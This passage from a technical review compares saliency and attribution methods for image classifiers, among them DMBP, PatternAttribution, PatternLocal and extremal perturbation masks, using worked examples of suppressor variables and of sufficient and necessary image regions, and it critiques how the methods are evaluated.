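DMBP's loss increases a similar quantity. In a network without bias terms, the positive part y⁺ is the dot product of the image and the masked gradient, and the optimisation is designed to maximise it. The starting masks also tend to increase it, because they let through more of the signal from units with positive gradients than from units with negative ones, which is a softened form of Guided Backpropagation in the positive pass. Some of the sharp edges in DMBP's maps could therefore come from the image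 rather than from anything specific to the class. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect in DMBP than in Guided Backpropagation. The negative pass pushes its own gradient in the opposite direction, and the nuisance penalty ties the total to the score. If the remainder reaches zero in a network without bias terms, the two masked gradients together have the same dot product with the image as the ordinary gradient. DMBP also fits its masks separately for each class, starting from that class's output weights.

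### Randomising only the last layer

The best evidence that DMBP avoids the problem comes from the check that Guided Backpropagation failed. Ruiz and colleagues gave the last layer random weights, recomputed the DMBP maps and found that their rank correlations with the originals were between −0.03 and 0.02. Guided Grad-CAM's maps had correlations of 0.25 to 0.45. They conclude that the edges in DMBP's maps depend on the network's parameters.

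This conclusion goes too far, partly because DMBP's maps contain both positive and negative scores. Suppose a map scores two sky pixels 0 and two boat pixels 2 and −2, and the map for the randomised network scores the same four pixels 0, 0, 2 and 2. The rank correlation is zero, even though both maps give nonzero scores only to the boat. With absolute values, the correlation would be 1. Ruiz and colleagues don't say whether they used signed or absolute values. Sixt and colleagues had noticed that randomising the last layer sometimes flips the sign of an entire map, so they also compared each original map with an inverted copy of the new one.

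Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise deeper objections to the check. Maps of pure noise pass it easily because two random maps are uncorrelated. DMBP's insertion scores make it unlikely that its maps are pure noise, but passing the check adds little further evidence. Gradient times input, whose maps are noisy, would have been a useful comparison, but Ruiz and colleagues report correlations only for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

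Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers change. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, changing the layers above can't make the output depend on it, so the patch should stay blank in the maps from before and after the change. This applies to background that a network discards early. For DMBP, a moderate correlation between absolute values after randomising the last layer would have been a better sign than no correlation.

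Failing the check is not decisive either. Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches and found that Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output much better than gradient times input did. This is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' result if Guided Backpropagation finds regions that matter for recognising any object but doesn't show which class they support.

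A fuller version of the check predates DMBP. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) presents a related approach that removes units separately for each image. Its experiments randomised every layer of ResNet50 in turn, from last to first, on 1,000 ImageNet images, and measured rank correlation with and without absolute values. The same test on DMBP would show whether the edges in its maps remain when the lower layers are also randomised. If they did, the alignment theory would be the likely explanation.

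### Signed maps for newer networks

No later paper appears to have evaluated DMBP, and applying it to a vision transformer would require changes because attention isn't piecewise linear. A transformer's attention weights are no substitute. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that very different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction, and the weights are never negative, so they can't mark evidence against a class. Recent research has produced several signed alternatives.

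*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM for vision transformers. These models cut the image into patches and collect information from them in a class token, which they use for the prediction. Each patch supplies the class token with a vector, weighted by attention. BiCAM multiplies this vector by the gradient of the class score to estimate whether it raises or lowers the score, then scales the result by a smoothed version of the attention weight. It sums these values over the last eight of the twelve layers and keeps their signs.

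On VOC images, the positive regions matched the target object slightly better than those of the best competing method, with an intersection over union of 0.37 compared with 0.36. Su and Luo also compared the negative regions with objects of other classes and got 0.26. This comparison has the same weakness as the complementary insertion score, because another object can be in the image without lowering the target's score.

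Su and Luo also removed patches in order of attribution and measured how much longer the prediction lasted when the lowest-scored patches went first. BiCAM scored 0.46 on VOC, against 0.43 for the best competitor. They chose the settings with the best localisation, but these were not the most faithful. Smoothing the attention weights more strongly raised the score from 0.46 to 0.49 but reduced the overlap with the object from 0.37 to 0.21. Using all twelve layers also made the maps slightly more faithful but much less well localised.

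*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a similar conflict for a different family of signed backward rules, which have an adjustable temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the map on the strongest paths through the network. With the settings chosen for localisation, 71% of the attribution in a vision transformer fell inside the object's outline, compared with 64% for the best existing method. But removing the 20% of the image with the highest scores lowered the class output less than the same test did for several less sharply focused methods, so the sharp maps were worse at finding what the network needed. VGG16 and ResNet50 showed the same pattern. The paper acknowledges that sharper maps can leave out evidence the network uses outside the object.

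Zimmermann and Loho's SplitCAM combines feature maps with gradients from their exact split of a classifier into two networks. On VGG16, the version with the best localisation placed 65% of its attribution on the object, but scored 4.72 on a removal test, worse than the 3.57 for random maps (lower is better). A version computed two layers later scored 2.73, but placed only 56% of its attribution on the object. The first version beat random maps on another removal test, so the comparison depends partly on how the evaluator removes pixels.

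*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct test of the discarded content. It divides the image regions processed by a vision transformer into twenty groups, with ten available for the explanation and ten for whatever it leaves out. A small substitute model receives only the locations of the first ten groups and has to reproduce the transformer's decision about one class. If the discarded groups contained evidence the substitute needed, its agreement with the transformer would fall. DMBP doesn't test its remainder this way, since its penalty only pushes the remainder's contributions to add up to zero.

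Tredowicz and colleagues then replace the substitute with a scorecard that adds points when a group covers enough of the image. Across twenty randomly chosen ImageNet classes, scorecards that count only positive evidence matched the transformer's decisions 98.4% of the time, with both kinds of decision weighted equally. The scorecard for "school bus" includes a group for the road beneath the bus, so the method can keep background that helps to reproduce the decision.

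Most of the images in that test were easy to reject. When the alternatives were the five classes most similar to the target, agreement fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. High agreement also doesn't prove that the transformer itself doesn't use the discarded regions, because the remaining groups may contain enough information to reach the same answer another way.

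## Separating signal from distractor with the help of data

DMBP and the gradient methods compute a map from a trained network and a single image. These may not be enough to tell whether a pixel is evidence about the class or only helps to cancel noise in another pixel, because this depends on how the pixels vary together across many images. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses training data to learn which part of a unit's input carries the information the unit extracts. It begins with a linear model of two features, simple enough to work out the right answer by hand.

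### Why weights follow the distractor

Let y be the quantity that a model has to recover, and let e be random noise that is independent of y. The model receives two features:

x = (y + e, e).

Only the first feature contains y, and the noise e obscures it. The weights w = (1, −1) recover y exactly, because (y + e) − e = y. Kindermans and colleagues call y·(1, 0) the signal and e·(1, 1) the distractor, which is the part of the input that carries no information about the target.

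For y = 1 and e = 0.5, the input is (1.5, 0.5) and the output is 1. Gradient times input gives (1.5, −0.5), which sums to the output but mixes the signal's contribution, (1, 0), with the distractor's, (0.5, −0.5). The distractor's two values cancel in the sum but still change the map at each feature. DMBP returns the same map because it learns masks only for hidden layers, which this model lacks, and Ruiz and colleagues define the map of a linear model as its weights times its input.

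The weights must have a dot product of 1 with the signal direction (1, 0) and 0 with the distractor direction (1, 1). If the noise entered the first feature twice as strongly, so that x = (y + 2e, e), the weights would have to change to (1, −2). The second feature would then have the larger weight in magnitude, even though it contains no information about y.

If the signal changed instead, so that half of y also entered the second feature and x = (y + e, y/2 + e), the right weights would be (2, −2), twice as large as before but pointing in the same direction. With two features, the distractor alone determines the direction of the weights, up to sign.

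Kindermans and colleagues therefore distinguish the filter from the pattern. The filter is the weight vector, which extracts y from the input. The pattern is the direction in which the input changes when y changes, here (1, 0). The filter alone does not determine the pattern. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights that cancel noise in one dataset would combine separate pieces of evidence in another whose features are independent.

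### Learning the pattern

Let y now stand for the output w·x of a single linear unit. We want to split the input into x = s + d, where the signal s produces the whole output (w·s = y) and the distractor d produces none of it (w·d = 0). Infinitely many splits meet these conditions, because any direction u with w·u ≠ 0 gives a valid signal estimate s = uy/(w·u), with d = x − s.

Kindermans and colleagues add a criterion that uses data. Once the estimated signal S(x) has been subtracted from the input, the remainder should be useless for predicting y. They measure this as

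ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))),

where v ranges over all ways of combining the remaining features linearly. The best value is 1, which requires every feature of the remainder to have zero covariance with y. It follows that cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y]. If the signal varies along a single direction, S(x) = a·y, the right-hand side equals a·var[y], so

a = cov[x, y] / var[y].

In the two-feature example, the first feature's covariance with y equals the variance of y, and the second feature's covariance with y is zero, so the pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying the pattern by the weights and the output gives the attribution (1, 0).

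The table compares this answer with two other assumptions about the signal, again for y = 1 and e = 0.5. Kindermans and colleagues argue that Guided Backpropagation implicitly makes the second assumption.

| Assumption | Estimated signal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input is signal | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| The signal varies along the weights | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| The signal varies along the pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

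All three attributions add up to the output, so checking the total can't identify the right one.

The criterion penalises signal left in the remainder but not distractor left in the estimated signal. It therefore does not penalise treating the whole input as signal, which leaves no remainder from which to predict y. Only the assumption that the signal varies along a single direction rules this out.

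### Two patterns for a ReLU unit

A ReLU blocks negative outputs, so a unit's weights only have to cancel the distractor in inputs that activate the unit. Suppose a unit with weights (1, −1) outputs 1 for half of its inputs and −1 for the other half. The active inputs are (1 + e, e) and the inactive ones are (e, 1 + e), where e is noise with mean zero. The covariance formula gives the pattern (0.5, −0.5) and hence the attribution (0.5, 0.5), which is split equally between the two features even though the second is pure noise whenever the unit is active.

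Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for positive outputs and another for the rest. They split the covariance into a part from each group of inputs and require the signal to match each part separately. If E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive output, the pattern for those inputs is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y]).

The denominator scales the pattern so that w·a₊ = 1. In this example a₊ is (1, 0), as it should be.

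The formula also has a weakness that Kindermans and colleagues don't discuss. It subtracts the average output over all inputs, E[y], instead of the average over the active ones, so the pattern depends on the distractor's mean. They state that the two-part estimator solves their original linear example, but it does so only if e averages zero. If y is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and e averages 0.5, the formula gives a₊ = (1.75, 0.75). The attribution for y = 1 is then (1.75, −0.75), which is further from (1, 0) than gradient times input was. Most units inside a network receive their inputs from other ReLUs, which never output negative values, so the distractors in those inputs probably rarely average zero.

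### From single units to VGG16

PatternNet and PatternAttribution apply these patterns to a whole network. Both run an ordinary backward pass but replace the weights:

- PatternNet replaces each weight vector w with a₊. The result is an estimate of the signal in the image's own colour channels.
- PatternAttribution replaces w with the product of w and a₊, feature by feature. The result is a heatmap of contributions to the score.

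Computing the patterns for VGG16 took three to four hours on four graphics cards. After that, each map needs only one backward pass, whereas DMBP optimises its masks separately for every image. Both pattern methods treat every unit separately and then chain the results, so the linear theory doesn't guarantee that the final map is right for a deep network.

Kindermans and colleagues learned the patterns from half of ImageNet's training images and computed ρ on its 50,000 validation images. Above the first layer, assuming that the signal varies along the weights was hardly better than choosing random directions. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. The single pattern and the two-part version did about equally well in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-part version did best in the final, fully connected layers. These results show that VGG16's weights do a lot of cancelling.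 They are weaker evidence about the quality of the maps, because the patterns were designed to score well on ρ.

They then tested whole maps by dividing each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replacing up to 100 patches, starting with the highest-scored, with their average colour. PatternAttribution with two-part patterns made the network's confidence fall fastest, by a large margin. The single-pattern version did worse than gradient times input, even though it had nearly matched the two-part version in most layers on the first measure. So a good estimate of each unit's signal does not ensure a faithful map.

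Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) repeated the patch test with more attribution methods in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*. PatternAttribution did about as well as Guided Backpropagation and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients. Its large lead in the original test was therefore partly due to which methods it was compared with.

They also found a case that PatternAttribution cannot handle. They trained a network on the same kind of noisy two-feature input, but with a target that stops rising once the signal passes 1. Beyond that point the gradient is zero, so PatternAttribution gives the signal a score of zero even though the signal produced the output. Integrated Gradients still gives the signal a nonzero score there, but it also assigns a score to the noise.

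Their remedy, PGIG, uses pattern-modified gradients in Integrated Gradients, which multiplies its averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the reference. PGIG beat all nine competing methods on the patch test, though several of them might have been better tuned. But it removes only part of the distractor. In the original linear example, with a reference of zeros, it gives the two features scores of 1.5 and 0. The zero is correct, but the 1.5 includes 0.5 from the noise, and the scores no longer add up to the output.

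### Suppressors

The second feature in the example is a suppressor, which improves the prediction without being informative by itself. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model that predicts the disease can use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age gets a substantial weight. In photographs, lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the one to be classified can play the same role.

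In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how common methods score a suppressor. Their example has two classes, labelled −1 and 1, and two features. The first feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second, the suppressor, is only noise, with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have correlation c. In the best possible classifier, the ratio of the second weight to the first is −c·s₁/s₂. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which they use for their plots, the two weights are almost equal in size.

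The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the gradient marks the suppressor. LIME and SHAP also mark it. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the input, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. Four methods, including the pattern formula, give the suppressor exactly zero, and all four use the correlations in the data as well as the model.

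However, using those correlations is not enough. One version of SHAP fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones and still gives the suppressor a non-zero score. The proofs also cover only a linear problem in which the suppressor is unrelated to the label. Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to carry a little information about the label, and acknowledge that the correct score is then unclear.

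Their analysis also shows that under pixel flipping, which removes features and measures how much the error grows, the suppressor's importance is proportional to c²s₁². A method that correctly leaves out suppressors can therefore score worse on tests of this kind, such as the patch tests. PatternAttribution's success on the patch tests suggests that its maps find regions the network needs, but it is weak evidence that they separate signal from distractor.

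### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the pattern idea to any classifier without changing its backward pass. Their method, PatternLocal, explains one image as follows:

1. Describe the image by a smaller set of features, such as the brightness of small regions. The method can also use the pixels directly.
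2. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model with weights w that imitates the classifier near this image.
3. Apply the linear model to the training images to get an output ỹ for each.
4. Weight the training images by their similarity to the image being explained.
5. Compute each feature's weighted covariance with ỹ, then divide by the weighted variance of ỹ plus a small constant that keeps the result stable.

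The covariances in the last step are the attribution map. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output instead of the true label because a map based on the label would explain the task rather than the classifier.

They illustrate PatternLocal with three features, x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d), and a label that depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The third feature is a suppressor, used only to remove d from the other two. For s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the gradient of the score is (2, 1, −1), so a gradient map highlights the suppressor. They calculate that PatternLocal returns a multiple of (2, 1, 0), which gives the suppressor zero weight.

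That calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although step 4 restricts them to a neighbourhood. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d all have a standard deviation of 1 and the similarity weights follow a Gaussian curve. If the curve's standard deviation is also 1, the suppressor's score is 18% of the largest score. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it rises to 32%, and as the neighbourhood shrinks further it approaches 50%, the figure for the gradient. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor but makes the explanation less local. In their simulation, PatternLocal's average score for the suppressor was close to zero, which would fit a wide neighbourhood.

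#### Results on synthetic images and brain scans

The main test used XAI-TRIS, a collection of synthetic 64-by-64 images with block shapes hidden in noise. In some versions the noise is smoothed, so background pixels can help cancel the noise on the shapes. All the classifiers had at least 90% accuracy. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the attribution in each map would have to move to match the true positions of the shapes.

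They report the results as curves. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated in unsmoothed noise. With moving shapes in smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than two simple edge detectors, which ignore the classifier. In another experiment, they gradually replaced unsmoothed noise with smoothed noise, and every method except PatternLocal got worse. This is the best evidence that PatternLocal reduces the effect of suppressors.

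PatternLocal had one advantage in the comparison because it had more settings to tune. It had four, LIME had one, and the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had none. For each dataset and noise level, an automatic search tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose maps best matched the true shapes on separate validation images. This tuning isn't possible for real photographs, because they have no true map to compare against.

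PatternLocal did less well on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows the distance to the true lesions and the share of attribution outside them, first for complete maps and then for only the scores above 0.9. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Distance, complete map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, complete map | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
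| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |

On complete maps, PatternLocal did only slightly better than LIME and worse than every other method tested, including the edge detectors. When only the top scores were kept, it had the shortest distance, but all five gradient-based methods still placed less of their attribution outside the lesions. The results of the gradient-based methods varied widely between images, however. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the restricted comparison more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions, but these results don't support their statement that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

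The method also needs aligned training images. Brain scans can be aligned, but a boat may be on the left in one ordinary photograph and on the right in the next, so covariances at a fixed position mean little. Gjølbye and colleagues say the method may break down on natural images. PatternNet is less prone to this problem because it learns one pattern per filter, and a filter responds to the same feature everywhere in the image.

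### Should a suppressor score zero?

Haufe and colleagues use suppressors in a broader argument that research on explanations needs formal definitions. It has three premises:

1. People use attribution maps to check models against expert knowledge, detect unwanted shortcuts, discover new associations and choose what to change in the world.
2. These uses assume that a marked feature is statistically associated with the target.
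3. Popular methods mark suppressors, which have no such association.

They conclude that these methods can't reliably serve those uses. They turn the second premise into a requirement they call the statistical association property. Under this property, a feature may receive a non-zero score only if it is associated with the target, so a suppressor should score zero.

The third premise holds, at least for linear models, because Wilming and colleagues derived the scores directly. The dispute is about the second premise. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Haufe and colleagues, but earlier work defends the opposing view that a map should show what the model uses.

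Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take this view on causal grounds. To measure the effect of dropping a feature from a model's input, they propose averaging the output over the feature's usual values, whatever values the other features have. For the two-feature example, SHAP with this rule gives (1.5, −0.5) if both features average zero, so the suppressor keeps its score. The reasoning is that the model is a function whose output changes when the second feature changes.

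That change can matter in practice. If a faulty sensor raises the second feature from 0.5 to 1.5 and leaves the first alone, the output falls from 1 to 0, and a map of (1, 0) doesn't show that this can happen. In the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues, the output stays the same if the noise changes at its source, because both features then shift. A change in lighting similarly affects the whole scene, while a sticker or a damaged pixel affects only one part of it.

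#### Association with the target is too strict and too loose

The association requirement is too strict for features that matter only in combination. In Gjølbye and colleagues' three-feature example, the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so neither of the first two features is associated with the label by itself. Taken literally, the requirement rules out a non-zero score for either one, yet PatternLocal scores both, and Gjølbye and colleagues count this as correct. Haufe and colleagues themselves say explanations should help to discover diseases caused by interacting genes. Testing a feature's association with the label while holding the other features fixed would include such interactions, but it would also include suppressors again.

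A feature's association with the target also doesn't show that a model uses it. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes, in discussing benchmarks, that a trained model may ignore features that are relevant to the label. Haufe and colleagues treat association as necessary but not sufficient. Some methods based on covariance, however, give nonzero scores to features the model ignores. Suppose every boat in the training set is on water and a linear classifier gives the water a weight of zero. The water still covaries with the classifier's output, so the pattern gives it a nonzero value, and PatternLocal can do the same. PatternAttribution multiplies the pattern by the weight, so it gives the water a score of zero.

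For a linear model, the methods differ as follows:

| Feature | Gradient times input | Pattern | PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the model uses | Non-zero | Non-zero | Non-zero |
| Suppressor that cancels noise | Non-zero | Zero | Zero |
| Informative background the model ignores | Zero | Non-zero | Zero |

An attribution map that separates the background a classifier uses from the background it ignores should have a non-zero score in the first two rows and zero in the third. Only gradient times input does this. But it scores evidence and suppressors the same way, so a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

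#### Different questions need different maps

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction need an explanation that is true to the model, while researchers looking for genes related to a disease need one that is true to the data. In the paper's gene experiment, a SHAP variant that accounts for correlations between features found more of the relevant genes when the model used only a few features. The variant that ignores correlations did better when the model spread its weights over correlated features. Part of the choice can therefore be made when training the model rather than when explaining it.

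Haufe and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, and that no single explanation can answer every question. This concession weakens the claim that a suppressor should always score zero, but not the warning against treating a high score as proof that the model exploits an association.

*Feature salience* (2026) shows why the warning matters for finding shortcuts. A watermark on a photograph might be a shortcut if it appears mostly in one class. If it appears equally often in every class, a model may still use it to cancel the watermark's effect on the picture. Training the model to ignore the watermark would be sensible in the first case but could needlessly lower accuracy in the second. A model that cancels the watermark also doesn't necessarily do worse on pictures without it. In the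 two-feature example, removing the noise leaves (y, 0), and the weights (1, −1) still return y. The paper concludes that attribution alone can't distinguish a shortcut from this kind of cancellation.

Checking how often the watermark appears in each class would show whether it is a signal or a suppressor, but the developer would first have to know that the model responds to it. A map that gave every suppressor a score of zero would hide a suppressing watermark's effect on the model. For a linear model, a feature that gradient times input highlights but PatternAttribution does not is probably a suppressor. This comparison is not reliable for deep networks, where errors in the estimated patterns can also make the two maps differ.

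## Searching for the smallest image region that keeps the prediction

PatternNet and PatternLocal estimate what matters from how pixels vary together across many images. A more direct approach is to hide part of one image, run the classifier again and see whether the prediction changes. Trying every region is impractical because even a grid of 7 by 7 squares has over 500 trillion combinations. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, therefore treated the search as an optimisation problem and used gradient descent to gradually reshape a mask over the image.

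### Preserving, deleting or both

The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays as it is, a pixel with the value 0 gives way to a fill such as grey, noise or blur, and values in between mix the two. If x_m is the image after masking and S_c is the network's output for class c, the preservation version looks for the mask m that maximises

S_c(x_m) − λ · (area kept) − β · (roughness of m).

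Roughness measures how much the mask differs between neighbouring pixels. The user chooses the weights λ and β, which set the penalty for a larger or rougher mask.

The deletion version, which Fong and Vedaldi mostly used, looks for the smallest area whose removal sharply lowers the class score. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask unexpectedly removed a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They blurred each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. In some training photographs of chocolate sauce that they looked at, spoons seemed to be more common than jars.

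*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) combines the two versions. Its objective rewards a region that the classifier recognises alone and penalises any evidence for the class left outside it. The paper shows why this matters with a photograph of seals, in which the smallest sufficient region contained little more than part of one seal's face, yet the classifier was over 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the prediction was much larger.

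### What happens to the second dog

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on grass, and each dog covers 10% of the image. A classifier gives these probabilities for "dog" when only part of the image is visible:

| Visible part | Area | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 0.99 |
| Both dogs | 20% | 0.98 |
| Either dog and the grass | 90% | 0.97 |
| Left dog | 10% | 0.92 |
| Right dog | 10% | 0.90 |
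| Grass | 80% | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0.01 |

If we ignore roughness and set λ to 1, preserving only the left dog scores 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82, while preserving both dogs scores 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. The best mask therefore drops the right dog, even though hiding that dog in the full image lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.97. The deletion version removes both dogs, because hiding only one barely affects the prediction. The combined version also selects both.

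All three leave out the grass. Including it raises the probability only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.99 when both dogs are visible, which is too small a gain for the area it covers.

In this example, either dog is a sufficient region, because the prediction stays the same when the fill replaces everything else. Neither dog is necessary by itself, but the pair is, because the prediction changes when the fill replaces both. The network uses the dogs and the grass, since they all affect the output. A mask may therefore leave out background that the network used.

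Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ranked pixels by their estimated influence and restored them in that order until the classifier returned its original label. Across three networks and three datasets, this required about 4% of the image on average. A region that was both sufficient and necessary, and that also gave the original confidence, required about 53%.

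With 1,000 classes, an image region can keep the predicted label even when the classifier's confidence in it is very low. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient region kept that label with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger region that was also necessary reached about 0.76, and adding more of the photograph lowered the confidence back to 0.6. Those extra pixels affected the output, but a search for sufficient evidence doesn't need to include them.

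### Extremal perturbations

The result for the two dogs also depends on the price of area. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, preserving both dogs scores 0.88 and preserving the left dog scores 0.87, so the right dog returns to the map although the network hasn't changed. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this choice by fixing the area. For each area a, their method finds the mask m_a that gives the highest output. The final map uses the smallest area that reaches a chosen output S₀:

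a* = min{a : S_c(x_{m_a}) ≥ S₀}.

They set S₀ to the class score of the whole image and tried six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. The same procedure works for the deletion and combined versions.

To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by a one for each pixel to be kept. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a mask over five pixels should keep two of them and has the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0.1. Sorted, these are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the penalty is 0.22. A mask with the value 0.4 everywhere has the right average, but its penalty is 1.2. The penalty therefore pushes each value towards 0 (remove the pixel) or 1 (keep it). The penalty still needs a weight, but Fong and colleagues make this as large as the optimisation can handle, so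 its exact value hardly affects the result.

The method also builds smoothness into the mask instead of adding a roughness penalty. It starts from a coarse mask m̄ and computes

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v),

where k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off smoothly. Ordinary smoothing would average an isolated 1 with the zeros around it and so lower it. Taking the maximum keeps the 1 and gives it soft edges. The mask can never change faster from pixel to pixel than k does. During optimisation, a weighted average that favours the largest values stands in for the maximum, because a strict maximum passes its gradient to only one position.

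#### When part of an image scores higher than the whole

For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher class score than the whole photograph. Blurring the most influential 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. One explanation is that the other 85% of the photograph lowered the "porcupine" score on balance. In that case, the mask leaves out background that the network used as evidence against the class. The blur itself may also have added evidence for "porcupine". Fong and colleagues used the score before softmax, so the probability of "porcupine" didn't necessarily rise with it.

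Below a*, a larger area gave at least as high a score for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. Fong and colleagues take this to suggest that networks mostly accumulate evidence as more of the image appears. But the test is lenient, because it uses only six areas, so any image whose a* is 5% or 10% passes automatically, and because the method can choose a new region at each size. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to predict "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more from the same photograph changed the prediction to a newt.

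Fong and colleagues also argue that one extremal mask describes many others, because no smaller mask reaches the same output. This holds only for sufficiently smooth masks, and only if the optimiser has found the best one at every smaller area, which gradient descent can't guarantee. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, found that the original mask optimisation sometimes got stuck on a poor solution. They replaced the gradient of the class score with Integrated Gradients, using a fully masked image as the reference because its score should be low. Their method usually needs 10 to 20 steps instead of 300, but it can also stop at a local optimum. In one photograph of a Pomeranian, blurring 3.4% of the pixels cut the class probability from 100% to 4.8%, while revealing only 2.3% raised it to 82.9%.

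### Several regions can be enough

An image can have several regions that are each sufficient for the prediction. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch was enough to classify the object, but removing the patch didn't lower the network's confidence, so other parts of the image must also have been enough.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet validation image into 49 squares and searched for alternative regions that keep the prediction. The search added one square at a time, kept only the most promising combinations, and stopped when a region gave at least 90% of the network's original confidence. For 80% of the images, 10 squares or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the area.

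They report an average of nearly two non-overlapping regions per image, but their own breakdown gives about 1.2, since 79% of images had only one such region, 15% had two and very few had more. Both figures come from a search that may miss regions. Still, for roughly one image in six, a single preservation mask would have left out at least one completely separate region that was enough to keep the prediction.

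The size of the region also depends on the network. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. Sufficient regions covered 5% to 8% of the image for ConvNext and EVA, two families of large modern networks, and 23% to 25% for the older Inception networks. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small regions may be a sign of overfitting. The large networks may also be better at classifying mostly blank images, which would make their regions smaller even if they use the same parts of ordinary photographs as the Inception networks.

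### Guided feature inversion

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, start from the network's internal representation instead of its class score. In the first stage, their method looks for a small mask that leaves the activations h of a late layer almost unchanged. It minimises

‖h(x_m) − h(x)‖² + α · (average of m).

Using a late layer h can help identify what matters to the prediction, because a network gradually discards irrelevant content. But some of the content that affects h may not matter, because the remaining layers can cancel it. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, for example, the first stage marked both animals, although the network gave "African elephant" a probability of 95.3% and "zebra" 0.2%.

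The second stage separates the target from everything else by adjusting the mask to raise the target class's probability when only the marked region is visible and lower it when only the rest of the image is visible. For the target "elephant", the zebra becomes part of the background. When Du and colleagues chose "zebra" as the target, the method marked the zebra instead.

The mask is a weighted sum of feature maps from a late convolutional layer, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and rescales to run from 0 to 1. This construction helps prevent scattered artefacts, but it also means the mask can only mark places where those feature maps respond. The final version of the method replaces the penalty on area with a penalty on the feature maps' weights. Halving all the weights doesn't change the rescaled mask, so the objective doesn't directly minimise the region's size.

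Du and colleagues give an example similar to the photograph of two dogs. In a picture of several cars, the first-stage mask mostly highlighted the car in the centre, which they say was enough for the network to classify the image. They don't report whether hiding the other cars changed the output.

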